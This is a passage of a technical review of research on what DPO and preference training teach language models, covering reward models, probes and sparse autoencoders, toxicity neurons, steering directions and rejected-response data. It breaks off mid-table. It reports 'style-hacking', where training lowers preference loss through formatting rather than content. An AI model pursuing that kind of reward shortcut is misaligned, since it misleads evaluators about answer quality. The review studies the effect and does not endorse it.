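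The difference also affected the results of further training. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds of training on new pairs of its responses, labeled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. After the first DPO training, an automated judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 10.1% of the time, with a correction for length. This rose to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

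A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether models score responses according to what the request calls for. Each prompt has four responses in different styles, and rewritten versions of the prompt each make a different one the right choice. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time. A DPO-trained model with the same base did so 55.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the 24 models and scoring methods tested reached only 70%, so explicit models also often fail to pick the response that suits the request.

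Explicit reward models are sensitive to wording too. In *reWordBench*, rewriting both the prompt and the responses lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by training the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat questions, the average drop in accuracy across all their alterations, including typos and added punctuation, shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. This training adds the information that two texts mean the same, which an ordinary preference pair leaves out, but not the reason any response lost.

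There is also evidence that DPO can act on meaning. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on only English data made several multilingual models less toxic in other languages. Transfer was better when a model represented a sentence and its translation similarly. The researchers measured what the models wrote, not how accurately they ranked pairs, but the result would be hard to explain if DPO changed only the probabilities of particular English words. It is consistent with the analysis of models whose representations can change during training, and it counts against applying the theorem about the frozen model directly to real DPO.

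### Judging without being able to generate

The gap might instead come from the difficulty of the task. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes it largely to the fact that DPO trains the model to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. If that were the whole explanation, implicit models would do worse even if they paid no special attention to wording.

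Razin and colleagues argue against this with the route-finding puzzle, where generating a correct answer is much harder than checking one. The implicit models could not generate correct routes, but they checked routes slightly more accurately than the explicit models, which scored 98.0%.

An implicit reward measures the *change* in a response's probability, so a response can have a high reward and remain extremely unlikely. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without making any correct answer more than e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produced a correct route once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank routes perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in seven million attempts.

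The researchers also ruled out two technical differences as causes of the gap. It remained when explicit models averaged the representations of all the tokens in a response, and when implicit models left out the reference model. Reward models that answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response is correct behaved much like explicit ones, and the gap appeared with them too.

To rank routes so well, the implicit models must have learned something close to the true rule, because a route and a non-route can contain the same numbers in a different order. But they could use it only to judge routes, not to write them. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes a related problem, where running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. A good score on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about what a DPO-trained model will write.

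### Signals in the opening words

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so researchers can examine which part of a response contributes most to it. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that much of the difference between chosen and rejected responses lies near the beginning. They cut every response in three preference datasets to a fraction of its length, then trained explicit reward models from a small Gemma model. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Skywork, one of the three datasets.

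| Share of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 73.91% | 65.96% | 24.90% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 73.27% | 72.16% | 25.19% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 71.94% | 69.71% | 24.85% |
| 33% | 70.00% | 70.18% | 62.44% | 23.51% |
| 25% | 69.92% | 63.55% | 55.62% | 21.13% |

The reward-model columns show accuracy on RewardBench. The DPO column shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one, corrected for length. This figure was 21.45% before training. Removing half of every response barely reduced performance, and on one dataset it improved it. Removing three quarters eliminated the benefit of DPO.

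The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. Training on only the first 40% of each Skywork response raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 70% to 81% but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. The improvement in reasoning is odd, because the final answer is usually in the part that was cut. The endings may contain formatting habits, like the boxed answers in RewardBench, that mislead a model trained on full responses.

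DPO also has its largest effect near the start of a response. Qi and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model differed most from its reference model in the first tokens and became more like it at later positions. Having the DPO model write only the opening and the reference model write the rest gave a better balance between reward and drift from the reference model than blending the two uniformly.

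A signal that appears early in a response can still reflect its meaning. Qi and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. One answer's first sentence is right and the other's is wrong, so the opening contains the actual reason for the label. But an early signal would also appear if a model judged responses by their tone or apparent competence. On pairs labelled for truthfulness alone, reward models trained on the first fifth of each response reached 81% accuracy, compared with 85% with full responses. Either most false claims come very early, or a model can often guess which response is less truthful before reaching the falsehood. Keeping the same percentage of each response also preserves a clue about length, since a fifth of a long response is still longer than a fifth of a short one.

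Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from human values. The citation pair shows how. The rejected response is longer because it includes a 20-word reference to an invented article. When both responses are cut in half, the reference is removed and only text from the summary remains, with about ten more words of it in the rejected response. The model then learns to avoid those extra words, although nothing was wrong with them.

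## What preference training changes inside the model

A model that avoids both invented citations and sneers may have an internal feature for each fault, or a single feature for bad responses in general. Its benchmark scores could be the same either way. To test for separation, the third meaning of "learning why", researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text.

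### What probes and sparse autoencoders can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for rudeness, researchers run the model on polite and rude texts, record an activation vector x for each, and fit weights w and a bias b so that σ(w·x + b) predicts which texts are rude. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about rudeness, and w is a direction in activation space that correlates with rudeness.

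With a probe, researchers have to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of features from unlabelled activations. It computes the features f from x, then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature's direction is a column of D. Researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "list formatting".

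If a probe can detect rudeness from a model's activations after DPO, researchers still need to run it on the starting model, which may have represented rudeness just as well. To learn whether the model uses this information, they also need to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

Failing to find a concept in a model is weak evidence that the concept is absent, particularly when the search uses sparse autoencoders. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* lists several published problems with them. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features, and some trained on a chat model missed the direction that controls refusals.

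### Toxicity before and after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO against toxic language, and also intervened on the model. GPT-2 medium is small and was already old at the time. A probe trained on the original model separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy, so the model already represented toxicity before any preference training.

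They then looked for the neurons that produce toxic text. Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed vector vᵢ, multiplied by the neuron's activation mᵢ, to a running state x that later layers use. The activation is mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ·x), where kᵢ is a second fixed vector and GELU is a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. So kᵢ determines when the neuron activates strongly, and vᵢ determines which words it then makes more likely.

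Some neurons had a vᵢ that pointed in nearly the same direction as the toxicity probe. One of these vectors promoted swear words, another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", and another promoted sexual terms. GPT-2 therefore already represented some kinds of toxicity partly separately. When Lee and colleagues subtracted one of these vectors from the final state, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

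The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia prompts. In each pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected response was one steered towards toxicity with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model, including in the toxic neurons.

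Training shifted the state x that reached those neurons by a roughly constant offset, moving it out of the region where they fire. For example, if kᵢ·x is 2 before training, the neuron's activation is about 1.95. An offset that lowers kᵢ·x to −1 lowers the activation to about −0.16, so the neuron adds almost nothing even though its weights are the same.

The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but these neurons were mostly inactive on the test prompts. An inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of its vector, so these neurons still contributed to the offset. DPO had therefore left the capability for toxic text in place and trained the model to bypass it through these distributed changes.

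Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. They used the same pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then used activation patching, running each original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of the toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should have reproduced most of its effect.

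| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Share of the drop from patching all neurons that came to add less toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of DPO's effect. Most of it came from slight changes in the activations of neurons throughout the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less toxicity to the state than before and the others added more, so the net effect was the difference between two large opposing sums.

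Yang and colleagues sort the neurons in the last column into four groups by whether vᵢ points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Nearly any neuron would fit into one of these groups, and together they make up about half the network. The groups describe how widely the change is spread, but they are not four separate mechanisms. Shares can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that had the opposite effect.

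Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without any preference data, which bears more directly on what the pairs taught. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but also lowered text quality somewhat. They also replaced the probe with a direction computed from ten words, five toxic ones and five friendly ones such as "hello" and "peace". With 60% of neurons changed, this version reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and almost as much in the other two.

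So the 24,576 pairs seem to have taught the models little about what toxicity is. This is good evidence for the second view, that training attaches a value to a concept the model already has. But toxicity is an unusually favourable case because a handful of swear words is enough to identify it, whereas no list of ten words would identify invented journal articles. The pairs also contained only one kind of fault, and the researchers had created the rejected responses by pushing along a single direction.

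Yang and colleagues came closest to studying several faults at once in a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium. They replaced the single toxicity direction with three, each associated with different toxic words. Most neurons' vectors did not line up consistently with all three. A neuron's vector could point towards one kind of toxicity and away from another, so changing the neuron's activation could reduce one kind and increase the other. The overall toxicity score could therefore fall while one kind of toxicity became more common. The inconsistent alignment also made it hard to sort neurons into groups, and Yang and colleagues left the question for later work.

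### Reading the feedback from activations

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the training feedback. They define a learned feedback pattern as an activation pattern that a model acquires during preference training and that improves its performance on the training task. If a probe can read these patterns, its predictions should match the feedback the model received.

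They set three tasks:

- Three models with 70 to 160 million parameters learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so each word had a known value.
- The same models and the larger Gemma-2b learned from Anthropic's pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO.
- These four models also learned from pairs in which the more toxic response was the chosen one, again using DPO.

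For the film reviews, the researchers wrote sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They took activations from the five layers that training had changed most and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implicit penalty for "awful". The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations and compared its predictions with VADER's ratings.

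The probes' values matched the words' ratings very poorly. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models. Only the highest value was statistically distinguishable from zero. One model's probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although its rating was 2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the right sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words.

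These figures don't show that the models failed to learn the ratings. Marks and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too fine-grained for a linear probe, and that the models had less chance to learn about rare words. The probe could also predict its target perfectly and still estimate the reward badly. The distance between "great" and "okay" reflects every difference between the two words, including how common they are and where they usually appear, and the researchers supplied the plus or minus sign themselves.

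On the other two tasks, probes only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and they were at least 99.8% accurate for every model. That accuracy isn't strong evidence that the models had learned the feedback. One task penalised toxicity and the other rewarded it, and the researchers swapped the labels to match, so a probe that only detected toxic text would have done well on both. Lee and colleagues had built such a probe from a model with no preference training. Marks and colleagues compared their film-review probes with an untrained probe, not with probes on the starting models, so their results can't show how much of this information came from training.

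To test whether the models used some of the features, the researchers had GPT-4 pick those whose descriptions seemed relevant to film-review sentiment, then set them to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The selected features therefore mattered a little in two of the models, but most of the reward did not depend on them.

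### Style features and alignment features

In Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, the researchers reversed the approach. Instead of training a model and then searching its activations, they forced preference training to work through features that people can read. They froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached a published sparse autoencoder to layer 12 of each. The only thing they trained was an adapter, a small added network that reads the activation x and decides how much to raise or lower each feature:

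v = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0), where z = Ax + a

Here A and a are learned weights, and τ is a learned threshold for each feature. If a component of z lies between −τ and τ, the adapter does not change that feature. Otherwise it amplifies or suppresses the feature, and the autoencoder turns the result into a change to x. A penalty on the size of v keeps the number of changes small. On average, the adapter altered 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

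The training data were pairs from UltraFeedback, labelled by a reward model. The loss was SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here x is again the prompt. Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in a response, turns each total log-probability into an average per token. The constant γ sets the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. As in DPO, no term in the loss specifies what was wrong with the rejected response.

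A language model then sorted the features into categories based on their descriptions. "Style" covered features such as list formatting, punctuation and markup, and "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. Ferrao and colleagues measured each category's share of active features, then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and recorded the loss.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
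|---|---|---|
| Style features: share before training | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Style features: relative change in share | +155% | +256% |
| Alignment features: share before training | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Alignment features: relative change in share | −44% | −54% |
| Loss of the original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment changes switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
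| Loss with style changes switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| Loss of a new adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Style features rose from about a fifth of the active features to about half in the smaller model, and from an eighth to two-fifths in the larger one. In the smaller model, switching off the style changes raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as switching off the alignment changes. In the larger model, it raised the loss between 5 and 6 times as much. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the adapter satisfies the preference loss by improving presentation instead of content.

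This is the most direct internal evidence for the first view, but the ratios of 37 and 6 overstate it. In the larger model, switching off the alignment changes causes a drop of 0.21 when the style changes are active, but 0.89 when they are off. The two categories partly substitute for each other, so the result depends on which is removed first. Averaging over both orders reduces the ratios to about 10 and 3, which still favor style.

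Much of the improvement also came from features classed as neither style nor alignment. With both kinds of feature switched off, the adapters still kept 35% of their reduction in loss in the smaller model and 55% in the larger.

When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter for the larger model without access to style features, it reached almost the same loss as the original, 2.62 against 2.46 (last row of the table). The preference labels therefore allowed at least two very different solutions, including one that didn't use style, much as the bundled pairs with a citation and a sneer allowed several ways to divide the penalty. The original training had settled on the solution that used style. In the smaller model, removing style features left a much larger gap in loss.

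It is less clear whether the alternative solution was closer to the real reasons. When training excluded style features, the smaller model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the larger model's rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The new adapters may also have learned other surface features that the automatic sorting missed.

The sorting is a weak point, since its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ferrao and colleagues found that style features kept their advantage even under pessimistic assumptions about these errors. The meaning of the labels is a deeper problem, because a feature described as "honesty" may respond to texts *about* honesty and need not activate on an invented citation in an answer about sleep. A fall in the share of alignment features is therefore only weak evidence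 about whether a model recognises falsehoods.

It is also uncertain whether the adapter learned what ordinary preference training would have taught. It acted at a single layer, on one dataset, and it badly damaged the models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the larger model's score fell from 75.7% to zero. The same model scored 77.8% when all its weights were trained with SimPO, so the adapter caused the drop. The adapter also cut the larger model's win rate on an open-ended chat benchmark from 34.7% to 0.2%, and retraining without style features raised it to only 5.6%. An adapter that reduces the preference loss while ruining the model's answers may rely on style more heavily than full training does.

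The labels may also be part of the cause. They came from another reward model, and if that model gave higher scores to well-formatted answers, the adapter learned that preference from the labels. The experiment would then be better evidence about the labels than about any tendency of preference training to replace reasons with style.

### Whether DPO pushes in a single direction

The offset that Lee and colleagues found was nearly the same for every prompt. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this finding, claiming that DPO adds roughly one fixed vector to the model's activations and so changes the model's behavior without changing its beliefs. If that were the whole effect, DPO could hardly teach separate reasons for rejection, because it would change the activations in the same way whether the risk was a false claim or a sneering tone.

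The argument starts from how a language model chooses its next token. The model computes a final state h from the text so far, and each token has a fixed output vector e. A token's log-probability is h·e minus a normalising term, which is the same for every token. In a comparison of two tokens after the same text, that term cancels:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h·(e⁺ − e⁻)

To widen the gap by changing h, the most efficient change is always in the direction e⁺ − e⁻, whatever the prompt.

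Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) explain the limits of this result in *MetaSteer*. It is exact for one fixed pair of tokens, but the direction changes when the chosen and rejected tokens vary between examples. For longer responses, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the two differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so h differs between them and the normalising terms no longer cancel.

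In the citation pair, the responses diverge where one stops and the other goes on to give a reference, so the direction is the vector for the end of the response minus the vector for the first word of the reference. In the rudeness pair, they diverge at the very start, where one begins with the instructions and the other with the sneer. The algebra doesn't require these two directions to be similar. Jafari and colleagues point out that Raina and colleagues need an additional approximation to get a single direction for a whole dataset.

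Their measurements provide some support for it. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two general preference datasets and recorded the final-layer state for each held-out prompt before and after training. Most shifts in that state had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. When they split the shifts into independent directions ranked by size, the second was typically less than a tenth as large as the first.

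But these measurements were taken on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its internal states could not yet reflect a false claim or sneer in its answer. A shared shift could reflect a new way of opening a response. The measurements don't show how the trained model's states change halfway through an answer, when it is about to invent a reference.

A shift with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 to the common direction still has between 8% and 15% of its squared length outside that direction, which leaves room for smaller adjustments specific to a fault. Raina and colleagues suggest that preferences may cluster around a few qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which would allow for several directions.

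Ferrao and colleagues provide some evidence against the single-direction account. On UltraFeedback, fixed steering vectors reduced the preference loss much less than an adapter that responded to the input. They used a different model and an earlier layer, so both results can be true.

How well a single direction works probably also depends on the concept. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train their own adapter on pairs covering many concepts, which were named in the prompts. They compared its effect on 150 concepts with that of a standard linear method, which adds the average difference between activations with and without a concept. The effects were most similar for broad changes, such as switching language or output format. They were less similar for changes that depend on the content, such as how to frame an argument. The experiment tested their adapter rather than ordinary DPO, and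 compared it with only one linear method, so a low score does not rule out some other fixed direction. Still, a fixed direction would probably capture rudeness or excessive length more easily than an invented citation, which is wrong only because of facts about the world.

### The missing test for separate failure types

None of the studies described here trains probes for several failure types and compares them before and after preference training on mixed pairs. The toxicity studies compare models before and after training and include an intervention, but they cover only one failure type. Ferrao and colleagues used varied data but grouped features so broadly that false claims and unsafe advice would fall into the same category, if the grouping captured them at all.

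The missing experiment would start with responses that each contain exactly one fault. Researchers would train separate probes for false claims, rudeness and ignored instructions on the starting model, then train that model with DPO on a mixture of ordinary preference pairs, without labeling the faults. Afterwards they would reuse the old probes and also fit new ones, since training might change the direction that represents a concept. They would compare the result with a copy of the model trained on the same texts with shuffled preference labels, to separate the effects of the preferences from those of exposure to the texts.

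*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single steering direction works well when the activation differences within its training pairs point the same way, and poorly when they do not. As a simple first step, researchers could measure these differences for the citation pairs and the rudeness pairs. If the differences pointed one way for the citation pairs and another way for the rudeness pairs, the model would have distinct directions for DPO to use.

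The most important test would be the intervention, in which researchers remove the direction for false claims from the trained model's activations. If the model has learned separate reasons for rejection, it should lose much of its preference for true answers over false ones but still prefer polite answers to rude ones. If it has learned only a general sense of bad responses, both preferences should weaken. If removing a style direction does more damage than removing any of the fault directions, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the first view.

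The experiment might fail at the first step for some faults. If a small model cannot distinguish real journal articles from invented ones, the probe for invented citations would do no better than chance on the starting model, and preference training would have no existing concept to mark as good or bad.

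## Whether the kind of failure in the rejected response matters

Researchers don't need to examine a model's activations to test whether it learns why responses were rejected. If it does, replacing the rude rejected responses in its training data with false ones should change what it learns. Training it not to invent journal articles should also make it less likely to invent court cases. Few experiments vary the type of failure. More vary how bad the rejected responses are, or test the trained model on a new subject or in a new language, which gives only indirect evidence.

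### How bad the rejected response is

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied quality, not failure type. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. Some runs always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. Others always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one. These are the results for prompts from UltraFeedback:

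| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |

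On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. The imbalance was smaller on TruthfulQA, where changing the rejected response moved the score by 3.6 points and changing the chosen response moved it by 6.1. In another comparison, which kept the chosen responses identical, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added just 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

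The paper also cites an experiment by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who sampled several answers to each prompt and used the best as the chosen response. Performance was similar whether the rejected response was the worst answer or a random one of the others.

The theoretical argument concerns the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Write π_w and π_l for the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The best policy is then

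π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

Training makes a response more likely relative to others when it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in responses that are rare among the chosen ones, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency for good responses is the same with either set. The two trained models therefore give good responses about equally often.

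But they can make different mistakes. Suppose that β = 1 and that the reference model is equally likely to give a sound, a false or a rude answer. Of the chosen responses, 90% are sound, 5% false and 5% rude. Of the rejected responses, 10% are sound, 80% false and 10% rude in one case, and 10% sound, 10% false and 80% rude in the other.

| | Sound answers | False answers | Rude answers |
|---|---|---|---|
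| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After training, rejected responses mostly false | 94.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| After training, rejected responses mostly rude | 94.1% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

A test that counts only sound answers would give both models the same score, although one is much less likely to say false things and the other is much less likely to be rude. So even if the rejected responses hardly affect overall quality, the kinds of faults they contain may determine which faults become rare. The formula does not show that a real model would generalise this way, because it describes responses that the data already cover.

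*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes a stronger claim about one special case, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the model itself writes the rejected ones during training. At the start, the weight w is ½ for every pair, so the rejected responses contribute the average of ∇log π(y⁻|x). This average is zero when the responses come from the model itself:

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

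Only the push towards the chosen responses remains, as in SFT. With a small β, training stays close to SFT plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model throughout. This form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the chosen responses alone. In this setting, the rejected responses taught the model little that it could not learn from the chosen ones.

### Why rejected responses still dominate the loss

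Other researchers have found that rejected responses have too much influence. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO*, making the rejected response impossible is enough to minimise it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, compare how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability:

(∂L/∂π⁻) / (∂L/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. When π⁺ is 0.4 and π⁻ is 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to a change in π⁻ as to the same change in π⁺. If π⁻ falls to 0.001 while π⁺ stays at 0.4, the loss is 400 times as sensitive to π⁻.

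This ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the two derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to *log*-probabilities, as the bracket in the DPO gradient shows. A network also changes a small probability by proportionally small amounts, so its updates do not grow without limit.

A more robust asymmetry is that a response's probability cannot rise above 1, but its log-probability can fall without limit. A chosen response with a probability of 0.4 can become at most 2.5 times as likely, which adds 0.92 to its log-ratio. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20. At least 19.08 of this must come from the rejected response, which has to become about 190 million times less likely. Long responses start with probabilities far below 1, but many of their individual tokens are already nearly certain.

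Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, far longer than usual. The likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses collapsed, with the rejected one falling faster. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must have gained what these two lost. Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely, then less likely, while the two responses that never appeared in the data gained probability.

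Explicit reward models do not have this problem, because one response's reward can fall without another's rising. Yan and colleagues also found that training an explicit reward model was more stable than DPO on the same data.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict the finding about unseen responses. One of its theorems states that a DPO update does not change the probability of a response outside the data. This cannot hold in general for a real language model, because responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

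The size of the effect depends on where the rejected responses come from. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan models on maths problems. The chosen responses came from either the model itself or the dataset's solutions, and the rejected responses came from either the model itself or an older Qwen model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave an answer full marks.

| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
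|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Same model | Same model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Same model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Same model | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

When the chosen responses came from the smaller model itself, it scored 8.8 points lower with rejected responses from Qwen than with its own, and it ended up worse than before training. That is a large drop from changing only the rejected responses. But the rejected responses were poor maths solutions in both cases, so the drop has more to do with which model wrote them than with what was wrong with them. Yan and colleagues argue that a model's own responses start with a higher probability, so training can continue for longer before their likelihood collapses.

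### A strong push and a weak lesson

The two sets of findings are compatible because Cho and Yan and their colleagues measure how much training changes probabilities, whereas the experiments on quality measure how good the finished model is. A rejected response can cause most of that change without teaching the model much about what was wrong with the response.

The citation pair shows how this could happen. Suppose that after the summary, the model stops 50% of the time, cites a real article 20% of the time, cites the invented article from the pair 20% of the time, and cites a second invented article 10% of the time. If training removes only the first invented article and leaves the relative chances of the other options unchanged, the model will stop 62.5% of the time, cite the real article 25% of the time, and cite the second invented article 12.5% of the time. The loss falls, but the second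 invented article becomes more likely. It becomes less likely only if the update spreads to it from the first, which depends on how similarly the model represents the two.

Cho and colleagues provide some evidence that much of the push is unnecessary. In their variant of DPO, the probability of the rejected response is replaced in the loss by a mixture:

π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π₀

With λ = ½, this mixture cannot fall below half the reference model's probability, so pushing the rejected response down can add at most β log 2 to the margin. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 on IFEval with the variant and 72.7 with ordinary DPO. On school maths problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 30.0% with the variant and 27.5% with ordinary DPO. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they indicate that limiting the influence of rejected responses did not hurt performance.

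Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give a more general account of what preference pairs convey. They define differential information as whatever one would have to learn to get from the reference model π₀ to a target model π*. They represent it as a distribution over responses:

q(y) ∝ π*(y) / π₀(y)

If the target differs from the reference model only in being safer, this distribution favours safe responses. Won and colleagues then ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to the target when the chosen responses come from the reference model. Their answer is

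π_l(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( π₀(y) / π*(y) )^β

Suppose β = 1 and the target model invents citations a tenth as often as the reference model but sneers just as often. The ratio of invented citations to sneers should then be ten times as high among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones. On this account, the type of failure matters, because the rejected responses must over-represent the faults that developers want to remove.

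Won and colleagues also suggest a more favourable reason why chosen responses become less likely. Following instructions well involves many criteria, and learning them may spread probability over a wider range of responses. They tested a variant of DPO that raises the likelihood of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. On one dataset, the variant won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction following, while ordinary DPO won 25.4% to 30.0%. However, the variant did better on factual and reasoning questions. Learning some kinds of preference may therefore involve making chosen responses less likely. But a wider range of responses does not show that the model learned the criteria separately.

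### Changing the type of error

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the type of failure matters. Models rewrote good answers from UltraFeedback to introduce a particular type of error. "Correctness" errors included wrong facts and calculations, "logic" errors included contradictions and unsupported conclusions, and "hallucinations" were invented information. The rewritten answers replaced the ordinary rejected responses.

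Rao and colleagues trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that labels each response as good or bad instead of comparing two responses. The label is still binary and doesn't name the error. The table shows scores after training with ordinary rejected responses, followed by scores after training with the rewritten ones. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MATH | BBH |
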